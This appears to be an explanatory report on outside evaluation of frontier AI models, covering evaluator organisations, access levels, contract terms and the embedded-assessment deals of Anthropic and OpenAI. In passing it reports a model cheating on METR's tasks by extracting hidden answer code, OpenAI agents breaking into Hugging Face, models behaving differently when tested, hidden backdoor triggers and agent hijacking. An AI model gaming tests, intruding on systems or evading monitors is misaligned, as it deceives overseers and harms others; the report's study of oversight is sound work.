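# Third-party evaluation of frontier AI models: contracts, conflicts of interest, concentration and independent review

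## What do outside evaluators of AI models do, and who are they?

In third-party evaluation of frontier AI, nonprofits, private firms and government institutes test the most capable AI models and examine the outside companies that build them. They look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, for behaviour such as deception, and for gaps in the safeguards against misuse. Anyone can test a product that is already on sale, but to test a model before its release, or to see how a company uses its models internally, an evaluator usually needs the consent of the developer, the company that trains the model and normally decides whether to use or release it.

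### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. An evaluation is a structured test or investigation of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that carries out evaluations, whoever pays for them. An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator whose staff work inside the developer, with access to internal systems and people.

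Brundage and colleagues reserve the word "audit" for work that uses deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to measure its systems and practices against relevant standards. Few evaluations so far would qualify, if only because the standards are missing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, notes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that there are no technical standards for testing frontier capabilities, which makes results from different assessors hard to compare.

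Outside evaluators may test a model or examine the company that makes it. In a model test, the evaluator gives tasks to one version of one model and scores the results. Examining a company means asking how it guards its models against theft, who makes its safety decisions, and how its staff use models that nobody outside has seen. Internal use matters because a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for instance, examined the risk from AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apollo Research, another evaluator, argued in September 2026 that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo does embedded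 work and so has an interest in that conclusion, but its point about timing holds regardless.

### Why developers do not simply test their own models

Developers test their own models extensively, but they are judging products they want to sell. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. They also describe a less visible problem, which is that members of close teams stop voicing doubts. They liken the arrangement to companies "checking their own homework". Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators and so have a stake in the case for outside scrutiny. There is some evidence for that case, though. By the paper's account, the British and American government institutes found safety problems in unreleased models, and the developers fixed them before release.

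Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for developers not to publish all their evidence: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. An outside evaluator can read this material in confidence and publish a reasoned conclusion, but the public still cannot see the evidence and has to trust the evaluator.

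Developers also use outside assessors for practical reasons, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Confirmation means re-running or reviewing the developer's own tests, for example checking whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbes. Robustness means testing the same question with methods the assessor chooses, and supplementation means adding expertise or staff. The Forum treats outside assessment as a complement to internal work, with developers choosing the timing and depth they expect to be most informative.

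### One evaluation from question to decision

In June 2026 the nonprofit METR published its evaluation of whether GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, could automate AI research and development. METR judged the model partly against OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, which is set out in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Evaluators can also start from a risk model, a detailed account of how a capability could lead to harm. For example, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's institute, UK AISI, recommends test prompts that imitate a novice if the feared attacker is a novice.

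METR chose the scope of its evaluation, and its team focused more on capability than on alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend) because they considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models (METR, 2026).

OpenAI controlled access and, under a non-disclosure agreement, supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning, a set-up guide and answers to a questionnaire. An unrestricted version matters because testers who get only refusals cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or is blocked from using it. Developers also decide how much time testers get, and it is often short. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from September 2026, describes how SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model,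 cut down its plan to fit, and received only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, puts the time often needed for an independent evaluation at 20 business days or more.

METR ran the tests with its own suite of software tasks and its own harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. It measured the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes successfully half the time, based on how many hours the task would take a skilled person.

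METR also scored the runs, and the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on that harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Under METR's normal rule, which counts cheating as failure, the estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, over twenty times higher and outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.

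METR considered none of these figures robust. Its staff relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model would not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold. That judgment may well be right, but it rested partly on the developer's numbers, and the outside measurement alone could not have supported it.

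METR wrote the report, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it. METR said the review covered confidential material and changed no conclusions, though OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. Readers can judge such a report only if it discloses these circumstances. *Audit Cards (2025)*, which draws on 28 earlier works, proposes that every evaluation report cover who the auditor is, the scope, methods and access, the integrity of the process, and how the report is reviewed.

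The developer makes the decision, as METR's next test of this kind shows. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, and used five tasks. Its staff asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR signed off on the final text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that the company itself determined that Opus 5.5 was far from substituting for its researchers, and that external testing was consistent with this. METR had said that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the system card could mistake METR's findings for a stronger endorsement than they were.

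### How much a test result can tell

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who works on evaluations, also told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Each step from a single model to a complete system, and then to several agents acting together, adds new sources of variation. "It's a mess," she said. Evaluators also worry that models may recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

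Evaluation is difficult partly for technical reasons. OpenAI notes that performance on long tasks depends on the harness and the environment as well as the model, so a score measures the whole set-up. Testers also have to draw out what a model can do by refining prompts, adding tools or training it further, which is called elicitation. UK AISI wrote that it was far from claiming to elicit as much as a determined actor could. Testers will overestimate a model if they tune it on the same tasks they later score, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate. It also writes down its methods and the expected form of its results before a model arrives, which leaves less to improvise under a deadline.

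A positive finding is usually firmer than a negative one because it requires no extrapolation. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to produce an attack that succeeded about half the time. When testers find nothing, they learn only what they could not do in the time they had with the tools they chose.

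This is why UK AISI called the science too young to certify a system as safe. Better models have since made measurement harder, according to METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The results still have value, and Conrad Stosz of the nonprofit Transluce told NPR that they are among the industry's best evidence on safety. Mallen thought there was now fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it.

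### The organisations

Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI companies, estimated that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. These nine are mentioned most often in connection with frontier developers.

| Organisation | Legal form | Speciality |
|---|---|---|
| METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) | Nonprofit | Autonomous work by AI, automation of AI research, loss of control |
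| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Scheming: models covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Quality of alignment tests; tools for analysing agents' behaviour |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Biological capabilities and risks |
| Goodfire | Private company | Interpretability: analysis of a model's internal workings |
| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | Attacks on safeguards; robustness |
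| Faculty | AI business of the consulting firm Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Government body | Chemical, biological and cyber misuse; autonomy; safeguards |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government body | Cyber, chemical-biological and other national-security capabilities |

An evaluator's legal form can change. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, because it expected demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit could serve. It is also building a separate business in monitoring products. Evaluators also do different kinds of work inside a developer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire analyses OpenAI's models during training, mainly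 to help the company's own researchers. This is closer to contract research than to inspection. Transluce reviews OpenAI's alignment tests for gaps.

The field is only a few years old. According to TIME, Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations, and founded ARC Evals within the Alignment Research Center. Her group published work on GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and became a standalone nonprofit, METR, that December. The British institute began building its testing team in November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, and took its present name in February 2025. Apollo Research's list of assessments starts with GPT-4o in August 2024. For most of this period, evaluators usually ran a short test of a nearly finished model. That changed in 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and a series of similar admissions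 by other companies. In September, Anthropic announced an embedded partnership with Accenture, and the leading developers signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with independent evaluators or auditors. On 15 October, Anthropic said that METR staff had begun work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* puts their number at six. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. Some safety researchers told NPR that the terms were much narrower than OpenAI's chief executive had promised, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), carried by Boise State Public Radio. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes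 a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot for its own staff.

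## What must an agreement between a developer and an evaluator settle?

The service agreement sets an evaluator's task, access, payment, confidentiality and publication rights. For financial auditors, law and professional standards settle many of these terms in advance, but AI developers and their evaluators still negotiate most of them case by case. The White House accord of September 2026 did not change this, because its one-page text leaves open how independent reviews should work, as Reuters noted in October.

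Anthropic and OpenAI had made more specific promises earlier in September. In an essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of embedded evaluators. They would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Gyges (2026) quotes the pledge in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that METR is not. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with the same pledge for his company, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

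The term "employee-like" describes what evaluators can see, but employees normally may not publish what they see at work. A contract therefore has to settle access and publication separately, and it can be generous about one and strict about the other.

### Scope

The scope clause defines what the evaluator will investigate. A developer has reason to fear an open-ended search, which takes up staff time and may expose commercial secrets unrelated to safety, but an evaluator needs to be able to follow evidence that neither party anticipated when they signed. OpenAI describes a compromise for tests before release, in which the work is limited to a particular capability but the outside team uses its own methods and draws its own conclusion.

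An agreement needs a broader scope if the evaluator is to investigate incidents. METR's proposed approach, summarised in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the model's behaviour. An agreement that covered only the finished model would rule out most of this.

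An evaluation's conclusions apply only to what was in scope. An evaluator who finds no misbehaviour in one training run has learned little about the next one. A contract may also ask the evaluator to verify a developer's safety claims, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly confirm or refute. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but writes there in a personal capacity.) Unless the parties write down the claim before work starts, including the model version, period and conditions it covers, the evaluator has to choose an interpretation, and the developer can later object that it meant something else.

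### Access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the work may last. They combine these into three levels, each including everything in the one before.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
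|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query it before release; read its raw reasoning; use versions from different points in training and a version without refusals; switch safety filters on and off | Topics included in and excluded from the training data; the system prompt; the safeguards and how well they perform; assertions about internal test results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Train it further on their own data; change how it selects its output; see the probability of each piece of output and the responses of the safety filters | Settings used in operation; a detailed description of the developer's own test methods | At least 20 business days |
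| AL3 (white-box) | Read and change the model's internal states; inspect the safety filters directly | The composition of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days |

Deeper access can help a tester find rare behavior and hidden abilities. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). A tester who can see the model's output probabilities can estimate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. Training the model further can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden, and examining its internal states may help reveal whether it is underperforming on purpose.

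Developers have a real reason to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that a skilled outsider can use output probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, and that details of the safety filters would help an attacker. They propose letting evaluators work through an interface on the developer's servers, so that the model stays there, and adding temporary accounts and logs of who opened what. In January 2026 they considered AL2 clearly achievable with those precautions. At that time, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. The levels are based on public documents, and Charnock and colleagues concede that private practice may differ.

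When a report states the evaluators' access level, readers can judge how thoroughly they were able to examine the model. At AL1, Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators to catch only obvious vulnerabilities. Extensive access of one kind does not make up for limited access of another. For example, a hidden trigger planted in a model can escape black-box testing even if the evaluator has the entire training dataset. The scheme also leaves a gap for embedded evaluation. It covers tests of a model, so no level includes interviews with staff or access to a company's internal messages, and an evaluator with full AL3 access could still know very little about how the company behaves.

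### Time

Developers worry that a long evaluation will delay a launch and take employees away from other work. But evaluators who have three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or re-run failed ones, according to Charnock and colleagues. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. During a longer evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model, so the evaluators' careful results may describe a version that is never released.

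According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI found a serious weakness in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI changed them, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. OpenAI said that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, replied that the public had only OpenAI's word for it. The safeguards may well have been sound, and a clause allowing the institute to retest the safeguards in the release version would have let readers know whether they were.

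Investigators need time for a different reason. They cannot tell in advance whether the first batch of evidence is complete. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face incident. According to Reuters, they spent six days there over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If the agreement had limited them to two days, they would have written their report from a partial record.

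### Staff interviews

Employees know things that no document records, such as which tests a team dropped and why. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio that interviews help outside researchers find their blind spots. A developer may fear that a conversation will reveal more than a document review would, or that one engineer's guess will be published as fact.

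The contract has to settle who may talk to the evaluator, who else may be in the room, and whether the evaluator may use what it hears. In October 2026, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot that summer in which OpenAI allowed much less. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who had access to some technical staff and was escorted on the premises. During the autumn negotiations, the parties discussed having a developer's employees observe embedded teams at work.

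Few employees will criticise their employer in a supervised interview, so if there were no other interviews, readers should give little weight to a statement that staff raised no concerns. Even a promise of privacy may not be enough if management can guess who talked. An open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, lists protection from retaliation among evaluators' minimum conditions.

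### Confidentiality

Evaluators are small organisations that hold valuable secrets, and developers fear theft as much as careless disclosure. METR (2026) reported in August that it had experienced two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole an access key for publicly available models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, METR observed attackers probing its systems and trying, without success, to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

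Strict handling rules can reassure a developer. Under its published precautions, METR (2026) lets its researchers read transcripts only from models they are authorised to see, and most services accept logins only from approved devices. OpenAI was stricter in the summer pilot and required visiting researchers to use its own devices, which never left the premises. Such rules lower the quality of an analysis because fewer colleagues can check it.

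The definition of "confidential" affects readers more than the security measures do. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies routinely ask this of the firms they work with. But if "confidential" covers everything not already public, the evaluator can freely report only what an outsider could have found, and readers have to assume the developer approved every nonpublic fact in the report.

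### Work for rivals

An evaluator who knows how one company trains its models is unlikely to forget it when visiting the next, so knowledge can pass between companies without any bad faith. Charnock and colleagues call this the transfer of tacit knowledge. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion in October would have prevented evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

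The effect of such a clause depends on whether it binds individuals or the whole organisation. Binding individuals makes an evaluator somewhat less flexible, but binding the organisation would force each evaluator to choose a single developer. Readers would then lose comparisons like METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four companies. METR cannot have been under an organisation-wide ban, because it signed with OpenAI in November while its staff were embedded at Anthropic. Whether an evaluator may do other business with the developer it examines is a separate question, and the evaluators' open letter opposes such business.

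### Redaction

Redaction means removing confidential passages from a report before publication. The developer wants to keep secrets from competitors and attackers, while the evaluator needs to be able to support its conclusions, or at least tell readers that it could not.

In OpenAI's summer pilot, the company received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions, so a reader cannot know whether anything is missing. Reuters reported that the evaluators expected more transparency in future work. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR sent each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public one. Approval requires the company to act before a fact can be published, so facts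 that nobody there feels responsible for releasing are more likely to be left out than under redaction.

METR had better terms for its study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

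Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing what drives the speedup could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

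That is a serious argument, and it applies to AI research more than to most fields, because evidence of danger may also show people how to cause harm. But Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control, and that the field cannot develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgment. METR's own assessment supports her, since it describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several plausible interpretations. When evidence is that ambiguous, a reader who has only the conclusion cannot tell how much of it came from the data and how much from the evaluator's judgment.

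### Publication

The publication clause determines whether and when a report appears, and who has the final say over its text. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, about three weeks after Amodei's essay. One person said Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October.

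Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said that it did not accurately characterise all of the company's discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. These replies are compatible with much of what the sources alleged, because Anthropic confirmed that it reserved a right of approval with new evaluators, and OpenAI's denial covered only approval over the full text.

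METR published its own terms on 14 October. It asked developers to accept private interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Timeliness is easy to overlook in a contract, but a developer that can delay a report until after a release can keep the findings out of the public debate over that release without altering the report.

An approval right also distorts the published record. If a developer can block reports, it has selected the ones that appear, so a favourable report is weaker evidence than the same text from an evaluator who was free to publish bad news.

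Developers can influence a report without any such right. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the Hugging Face report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, stood by their findings, and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also acknowledged, as Reuters reported, that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A better publication clause would not remove that pressure, because the developer could still refuse the next investigation.

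### Termination

A developer wants to be able to end an agreement quickly if an evaluator leaks information or turns out to be incompetent. The evaluator needs protection against dismissal for an unwelcome finding. A contract could give the evaluator a minimum term, a notice period, and the right to publish its findings so far and disclose that its access has ended.

Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke at will any authority METR has over it, and the arrangement is indeed voluntary. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, made a related point to Reuters, saying that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR accepts no funding from AI companies, though it does use free model access from them, so it mainly stands to lose the ability to do this kind of work rather than money.

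Fixed terms weaken the threat of sudden dismissal, but the evaluator still depends on the developer for renewal. An evaluator on a pilot of a few weeks knows that the developer will soon decide whether to invite it back. Severe criticism from such an evaluator is more credible than usual, because the evaluator risked not being invited back, and mild criticism is somewhat less credible.

### Anthropic's three tiers

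On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced three tiers of evaluators, which Reuters described the same day. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Third-tier evaluators also get employee-like access, and their publication rights are similar to those of the second tier.

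METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff members have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with alignment colleagues. This arrangement is much freer than the escorted visits in OpenAI's summer pilot.

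Reuters reports that METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News lists the same three subjects, but as categories in which Anthropic may require redactions. If METR can see the architecture but not publish it, its conclusions can still take the architecture into account, which would be impossible without access. Some safety questions may depend on architecture, such as how much of a model's reasoning takes place in text that people can read. Legal privilege could matter too, since a company may describe an incident most frankly to its lawyers.

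Under the embedded programme, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question them publicly as long as it does not reveal the withheld information. Readers can therefore learn that something was redacted and whether METR considers the redaction justified. METR published a heavily redacted study of research speed three weeks later, but McCandlish described it as separate from the embedded programme, so it does not show how well these terms work in practice. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that study, a much broader right than it has under the embedded programme.

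SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company assesses its models' dangers and its own safeguards. SecureBio has already published a pilot review of the previous report. This time Anthropic must approve publication, and it has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterwards. SecureBio is thus asking for better terms from the company whose chapter it is judging, and that company can block an unfavourable review, though there is some sense in limiting a new partner's rights at first. SecureBio has tried to protect itself by publishing formal principles in July for staying independent of the developers it assesses (mattsbiodefense, 2026, in *Five Things*).

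The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, which is part of Accenture. Accenture has other business with Anthropic. When Anthropic announced the partnership in September, the details of Faculty's access and reporting were not yet settled.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Unlike Anthropic's terms for METR, they give each assessor a defined task and base its access on that task. According to OpenAI's announcement, which ITPro quotes, access can include unfinished versions of models, the code and data behind them, the company's monitoring tools and internal documents, and conversations with the staff who did the work.

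Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. Its subject is subversion, meaning a model's covert work against its developers' intentions. Apollo will assess four claims, quoted by Mowshowitz in thezvi:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests and adversarial probing do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

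Evidence can count against these claims, a property Cotra finds missing elsewhere. Some are also harder to establish than others. A single clear case would refute the third claim, but no finite search can prove it. The third also depends on the fourth, because part of Apollo's evidence is behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring has flagged. A clean record is therefore reassuring only if the monitoring would have caught an attempt.

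Apollo will publish two reports, the first on training incentives and the second on evaluations, internal deployment and detectability. Both will state what it could not assess. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also limit access for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, according to The Geek's Russian-language article *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. The limits on access may affect the result more than the redactions, because Apollo can describe the importance of evidence it has seen but can only guess at the importance of evidence it has not seen.

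The attestation rule covers what Apollo hears from employees. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team ignored a warning about a model, Apollo cannot publish this on the engineer's word. It must verify the claim independently, for instance from the team's records, or get a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

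The rule stops rumours from being published and protects OpenAI from an employee who is wrong. It also gives the company a say over whether facts that only its own people know are published. If OpenAI refused to confirm something, readers would learn of the refusal, but perhaps not enough to judge how serious the matter was. OpenAI once attested to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Charnock and colleagues class such yes-or-no statements as the minimal form of disclosure about internal tests.

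METR's agreement with OpenAI covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR will look for misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within the run and can examine intermediate versions of the model and records of the model's attempts at tasks. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote, quoted by thezvi, that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, has only preliminary agreement, and its scope is undecided. METR's findings will describe only one run, though a large and recent run is a sensible choice if METR can examine just one.

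In its six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, Transluce cannot publish results about the company's internal-only models, which nobody else can test. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, with deeper access and information on how test results inform release decisions. That information would bring Transluce closer to examining the company as well as its tests.

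Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings as the work goes on. Its analysis may make the models safer, but the agreement is not designed for Goodfire to tell the public whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.

### The charge that OpenAI fell short

Critics compared these terms with Altman's pledge. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main function. He still welcomed the agreements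 and the choice of partners. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called the agreements reasonable collaborations if they are a first step.

OpenAI describes the same terms as deep access. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors would see some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. The company told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and seek statements from the company about things they learn informally. OpenAI also says it developed the protocols with input from the assessors, and it presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord.

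The accord is much easier to meet than the pledge. In its reply, OpenAI clarifies that other employees are not entirely out of reach, but it does not dispute that evaluators lack Slack access or that their tasks are fixed. An employee can look at a second training run without a new agreement. On the evidence so far, the critics are right that this is not employee-like access, and OpenAI's case depends on what it does after the pilots.

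Three former OpenAI safety researchers agree with the critics. They regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's commitment and say the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. All three had been closely involved with the report on the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI had recently dismissed them. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information in some way during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified. One of the researchers, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why these negotiations were needed when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

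These accounts do not establish whether OpenAI had good reason to enforce its confidentiality rules, but the dismissals could make the clause about staff interviews less effective. Mowshowitz warns in thezvi of a chilling effect. An employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outsiders may decline to speak to Apollo even with permission.

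## How do governments hire outside evaluators or require their use?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to sign their agreements with evaluators and can decline to renew them. Governments can limit that freedom by buying evaluations for their own use or by passing laws that require developers to obtain them.

A public authority that buys an evaluation is the client, so it sets the task, receives the report and normally decides whether to publish it. When a law requires a developer to obtain an evaluation, the developer is the client and usually chooses the evaluator, but lawmakers can set terms that the developer and evaluator would otherwise negotiate, such as access, independence and publication. The European Union uses both arrangements, while Britain has mainly bought evaluations. In the United States, the federal government has relied on contracts and voluntary agreements, and a few states have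 passed laws.

### The EU AI Office's tender

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. In July 2025 it invited bids for technical assistance with AI safety. The July notice, reposted in licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), lists the tender at €9,330,000, while the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* had given €9,080,000 that spring. *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (Werner, 2025) says that bids were due by 25 August and that the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology.

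The Commission split the work into six lots that organisations could bid for separately. The amounts below add up to the lower total and come from *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a forum post by an adviser on EU procurement.

| Lot | Subject | € million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | 1.80 |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | 2.00 |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI systems | 1.80 |
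| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | 1.20 |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech | 1.20 |
| 6 | Software for testing models as agents | 1.08 |

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, bases the work on three articles of the EU's AI Act. Article 89 allows the AI Office to monitor compliance. Article 92 allows it to evaluate models to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a company comply, reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability.

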